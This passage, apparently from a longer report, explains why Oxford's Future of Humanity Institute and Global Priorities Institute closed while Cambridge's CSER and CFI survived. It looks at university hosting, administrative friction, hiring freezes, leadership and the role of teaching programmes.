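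GovAI also lost the ability to offer academic posts. Dafoe had been an associate professor at Oxford. Someone who wants to become a professor takes a risk by spending years at a think tank. The group's publications for 2020 and 2021 included papers for *International Organization*, *Security Studies* and *The Journal of Politics*. Its 2025 publications are mostly reports and papers on current policy, such as the labelling of AI agents under European law and the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates. It now does some of its analysis privately for officials and companies, so other scholars cannot check that work.

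Oxford's name probably helped the group most at the beginning. In 2017 few people had heard of AI governance, and a letter from Oxford was more likely to get an answer than one from an unknown charity. By 2021 the group had its own reputation, which it could keep after leaving the university. It still has some academic connections through its board members. Ding teaches at George Washington University, Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, and Ord is at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Oxford therefore still has people working on AI governance, in the Oxford Martin School, which first funded FHI.

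### GovAI in 2026

For 2026, GovAI planned to expand its research team by 25 to 50 per cent, open an office in Washington and take on about 100 fellows. It also planned a fellowship track for people in communications, operations and other non-research work. By November, GovAI listed offices in Washington and London and some staff in San Francisco, and said that more than a hundred people a year took part in its full-time fellowships.

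GovAI's stated aim has changed since Dafoe's agenda. In 2018 it was to help humanity through the transition to advanced AI, with a focus on extreme risks. GovAI now says it helps "decision-makers in government and industry", and that most of its work is about security and the economy. It lists eight research areas, including labour markets, competition with China and the military use of AI. The eighth includes speculative questions about what policymakers may face later, which were once the main business of the Future of Humanity Institute.

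## How the centres fared inside their universities

When GovAI left Oxford, it needed a charity to employ its staff and manage its money, because a university research centre is usually not a separate legal entity. The centres that stayed relied on their universities for this. FHI and GPI, which belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, had both closed by August 2025. CSER and CFI, which belong to a new Cambridge institute for the study of technology, are still open.

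### What a host controls

A centre needs its host university to accept and release donations, and only the university can issue contracts to the researchers a director chooses. University rules also set their pay and often the qualifications they need. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), an advertisement for the chief administrator of CSER and CFI's new host, illustrates the work involved. The manager oversees about £6 million of spending a year, as well as recruitment, committees, offices, safety and grants.

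According to Sandberg, FHI staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. One administrator jokingly named that amount of work "the Oxford". Sandberg also complains that the rules excluded people without a conventional academic career, which sometimes prevented FHI from hiring candidates from under-represented groups. When FHI moved to Trajan House, an office building it shared with GPI and several charities, university regulations even barred its staff from the nap room.

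Sometimes the rules stopped a project altogether. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the work, wanted to expand it to cover the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, and a donor offered to pay. The expansion never happened. Ough reports that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit's group wanted to hire software engineers from outside.

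A host university can therefore shut a centre down without forbidding any research, by approving no new contracts and letting the existing ones expire. FHI employed most people for two or three years at a time, so under a hiring freeze it could lose most of its staff in about three years.

### From the freeze to the closure

The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says it came as a shock. FHI negotiated occasional exceptions but could no longer replace most of the people it lost. The AI governance team left in 2021, and so did Cotton-Barratt, whose training programme could not take on new scholars.

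FHI remained productive for a while. In 2021 its researchers helped write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and they later began a programme on digital minds, which asks how people should treat AI systems that might be conscious. But Sandberg writes that the institute gradually lost its lead researchers and a promising group of junior ones. In June 2022 Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs, left. By then FHI had no more staff than when she arrived in 2017, and the faculty lent it a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. Also in 2022, FHI lost the ability to update its own website.

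To solve the institute's problems, senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive while Bostrom kept control of the research, which would have addressed Cotton-Barratt's main complaint about his management. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, and talked to the Faculty of Physics about moving there. None of these plans succeeded. Staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. They suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion.

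In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, after learning that Émile Torres had found it and it was about to come out. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and wrote out a racial slur. He called the email disgusting and apologised, but some FHI staff and outsiders disapproved of the apology. The university suspended him while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues. FHI's staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough was told that the university would not discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

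In late 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

### Explanations from both sides

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In his view, a flexible, fast-moving institute could not work well under rigid rules and slow decisions. Bostrom gave a similar explanation in a statement to the *Guardian*, which the Oxford Times quoted. He said pressure to conform had grown even though most of FHI's researchers were no longer philosophers, and he called the result "death by bureaucracy". All the former staff Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had designed the restrictions to throttle the institute.

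But Sandberg admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He thinks a group inside a larger organisation needs to share interests with it, and that both sides need to recognise this. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that in his time the institute had constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative.

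Ough lists some of FHI's administrative lapses. Staff used Gmail when they should have used university email, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These lapses are trivial, but an administrator who deals with similar ones every week may be reluctant to rush through the institute's next appointment.

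FHI also made bigger mistakes. It asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, and FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. Cotton-Barratt criticised Bostrom's management in his resignation letter, which reached the faculty without his intending it to. Bostrom thought the letter had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

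Oxford has said very little about its decision to close FHI. In a three-sentence statement to the Oxford Times, the university said that it regularly considered the best structures for its research, that it had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the institute's work. In a second statement, included in the student newspaper Cherwell's article *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement gave a reason for the closure, and the faculty has not published one.

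Bostrom told Ough that the university's explanation to him was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. The explanation fits 2019 quite well, when FHI had about 40 staff and, by Ough's account, had outgrown the faculty. Sandberg also says that the faculty had limited capacity to handle hiring. The explanation fits late 2023 less well, because the freeze had shrunk FHI and left much less to manage. Perhaps the faculty expected FHI to grow again as soon as it was allowed to, or was tired of managing it.

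Bostrom says he also asked whether the old email had anything to do with the closure, and that the university said it had not. The email cannot explain the freeze, which came more than two years before the email resurfaced. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *FHI has shut down yesterday* had been consulted, before the controversy, for a review of FHI's place in Oxford. The commenter wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" and doubted that the email had helped FHI to win allies. This doubt seems fair, since FHI badly needed allies at the time, but nothing on record shows that the scandal decided the outcome.

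Another commenter on the same post sympathised with Oxford and thought FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, for example with a paper proposing a British national institute for biological security. A third commenter replied that social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time, many of them far more controversial. That is a good answer, especially as the Oxford Martin School had encouraged its institutes to do policy work.

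Bostrom had once viewed Oxford more warmly. In a 2018 poem, he wrote that the university's "magisterial inefficiency" leaves hiding places where fragile weeds can bloom. FHI had such a hiding place when it consisted of four researchers in a corridor of rooms, with little money. It was harder to overlook once it had 40 people, famous donors and the largest gift in the faculty's history, and it had done little to prepare for the attention. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020.

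### GPI closes as well

GPI had the same host as FHI but a much more conventional academic record. In a footnote, Ough cites it as a comparable institute that survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, so publishing in respected journals was evidently not enough to keep it open.

Nobody seems to have published a reason for the Global Priorities Institute's closure. Its *History of GPI* records the date and the institute's achievements, and says that a community of interested researchers will continue many of its lines of work.

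Money is one possible explanation, because GPI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose 2023 grants may have been running out by the summer of 2025. Leadership is another, because Vivalt still had to return to Toronto in the autumn to teach when she became director, and a director with a permanent job abroad may not want to stay for long. The faculty could also have decided that it no longer wanted such institutes. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations.

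GPI's staff are less likely to have thought they had finished. Their research agendas still contained many open questions, and they invited readers to sign up for news of any future project to continue the institute's mission.

Research on AI governance continues elsewhere in Oxford, including at the Oxford Martin School.

### A new host in Cambridge

At about the time Oxford's philosophy faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts, Cambridge was bringing its two centres, CSER and CFI, into a new institute. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* announced the Institute for Technology and Humanity on 21 November 2023, with the philosopher Stephen Cave as director. The institute also included the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems as well as studying them.

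The centres kept their own names, directors and subjects. The Institute for Technology and Humanity calls itself an "umbrella structure" that houses them and helps them work together. It belongs to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, which is larger than any one faculty. CSER and CFI previously belonged to CRASSH, another interdisciplinary body, so neither has had to justify itself to a single-subject department. The new institute can appoint a historian, an epidemiologist or an engineer without the trouble FHI had over senior staff from outside philosophy.

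Cambridge's vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, publicly welcomed the new institute as a sign that the university was rising to the challenge of technology. Her support did not guarantee its budget, but FHI lacked similar support at Oxford. Cambridge also asks donors for money on CFI's behalf, while Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped FHI from raising any. Cambridge's appeal lists Imperial College London and Berkeley as CFI's spokes, but not Oxford, whose spoke Bostrom used to lead.

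Because the three centres now share a host, a cut to the School of Arts and Humanities' budget could affect all of them at once. They also have to share the institute's administrative staff.

### Degrees and lecturers

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) was teaching before it joined the new institute. By November 2023 its master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year. Its students included lawyers, journalists, artists, health service staff and senior people from most of the major technology companies. CFI had also just launched a second course, on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. Earlier that year it had advertised for an associate teaching professor who would also be its associate director for education.

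The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) later added a one-year master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. Applications were due to open in September 2024 for students starting in October 2025. The course covers catastrophic and existential risks, how to manage them, and their links with changes in technology and society. According to the University of Cambridge, students have at least 48 hours of seminars and ten hours of individual supervision, including six for a dissertation. CSER also has a doctoral programme, whose students present their research to the centre each year.

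To staff these courses, the Institute for Technology and Humanity has announced six new teaching appointments, two in each centre. CSER's were Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious diseases, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies the effects of AI on democratic institutions. CFI's were Dorian Peters, who specialises in designing technology for health and wellbeing, and Lucius Caviola, who studies how people make moral decisions. Caviola previously worked at GPI and now helps run CFI's admissions alongside his teaching and research.

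CSER's lecturers have to design courses, mark essays and sit on committees, which takes time from research. FHI's founders would have seen much of this work as a distraction. A one-year course also needs a syllabus that stays much the same from year to year, which suits an established subject better than the half-formed questions FHI liked.

### New directors

Connelly left the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) after about eighteen months as director, when Columbia University made him its vice dean for AI initiatives, though he remained on CSER's advisory board. CSER initially offered his successor only one year, according to its *Director (Fixed term)* (2024). It would use that year to argue for a permanent post, which depended on the success of the new master's course. The next director would also have to raise money and lead the effort to secure CSER's long-term future in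 the university.

S.M. Amadae, a political scientist with a tenured post at the University of Helsinki, took over in March 2025. At Helsinki she has worked on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to manage catastrophic risks. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* profile, she had also directed an international master's programme at Helsinki since 2021. That experience was useful because her own post might depend on such a programme.

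Amadae is still CSER's director in late 2026, well beyond the advertised one-year term. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's 2026 *People* page lists Rachel Adams as CFI's executive director and Cave as its academic director. Adams founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fairer ways to use and regulate AI. Cave also co-directs the institute.

Cambridge's centres are used to changing directors, whereas Nick Bostrom directed FHI throughout its existence. His taste in research problems gave FHI much of its character, but its reliance on him left it with nobody else to speak for it when the university suspended him.

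### Does teaching protect a centre?

One explanation for the different outcomes is that teaching and established university posts protect a centre better than donor-funded research posts. A master's course brings in fees, and the university owes its students the teaching it promised. Someone has to take over a departing lecturer's classes, whereas a research post at a place like FHI can stay vacant for years without affecting anyone outside the centre. Lecturers also meet colleagues from other departments on committees and examination boards, so more people in the university know what the centre does. FHI had no teaching duties, which may have left it without this kind of protection.

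CSER's advertisement for a director is the best evidence for this explanation, because it directly links a permanent post to the success of a degree course. The Oxford closures are consistent with the explanation, since neither FHI nor GPI became a teaching department, although FHI paid for some doctoral students and GPI trained young economists.

However, teaching can't explain how the Cambridge centres survived before they offered degrees. CSER lasted more than ten years before its first master's students were due to arrive, and it joined the new institute nearly two years before then. CFI also ran for several years before it taught a degree. The centres may even have been secure before they began teaching, since a university is unlikely to let a centre start a degree course if it expects to close the centre soon.

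The new posts are also less secure than they sound. *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, the University of Cambridge's advertisement for another CSER lecturer to start by September 2026, offered funding for three years in the first instance, about as long as an FHI contract. The lecturer has students and a course to run, which may make renewal more likely.

Cambridge did clearly advertise one permanent post, the institute manager's, which may matter as much as the lectureships. FHI had relied on a few exhausted operations staff, and later on part of one administrator's time. Cambridge's centres now have a manager who answers to the school and whose job includes helping them win and manage grants. If the main problem at Oxford was a lack of "operational bandwidth", a good administrator would address it more directly than a master's course.

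Other cases suggest that reliance on donor money does not by itself cause a centre to close. FHI's former neighbour, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, has grown into an institute with support from a private foundation. It appointed Thomas Douglas as interim director from October 2026, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New Interim Director for UOI*. However, practical ethics is a recognised branch of philosophy, so the Uehiro Centre could justify itself to philosophers more easily than FHI, whose interests included the physics of alien civilisations.

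Universities also close interdisciplinary centres unrelated to existential risk. In February 2026 University College London announced that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies that July. Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026) gives financial sustainability as the reason. A shortage of money may also explain GPI's closure, but it is a poor explanation for FHI's, because FHI could not spend much of what Open Philanthropy had offered it.

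The kind of host each centre had, and how well the two got on, probably explains more of the difference than teaching does. Cambridge put its centres in bodies designed for interdisciplinary work, and Price and Rees were senior members of the university who knew how to deal with it. FHI's hosts were philosophers who valued other kinds of work, and it spent little time trying to win them over. Reputation may have mattered too. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major supporter of effective altruism, saw his business collapse in a huge fraud in late 2022. Ough thinks this damaged FHI by association, and GPI's ties to the movement were at least as close.

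The comparison also contains fewer independent cases than it seems. FHI and GPI had the same host, so the same few people in one faculty may have influenced both closures. CSER and CFI have also shared hosts and many senior staff. The Oxford and Cambridge pairs differed in funders, subjects, teaching and politics all at once, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one of these.

Cambridge's results are not final either. CFI's ten-year Leverhulme grant has only just ended. Teaching has not stopped companies from recruiting CFI's staff. Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, one of its associate directors, to work on machine consciousness from May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. The initial funding for CSER's newest lectureship will run out in about 2029. If Cambridge then pays for the post itself because students need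 a teacher, the case for teaching will be much stronger.
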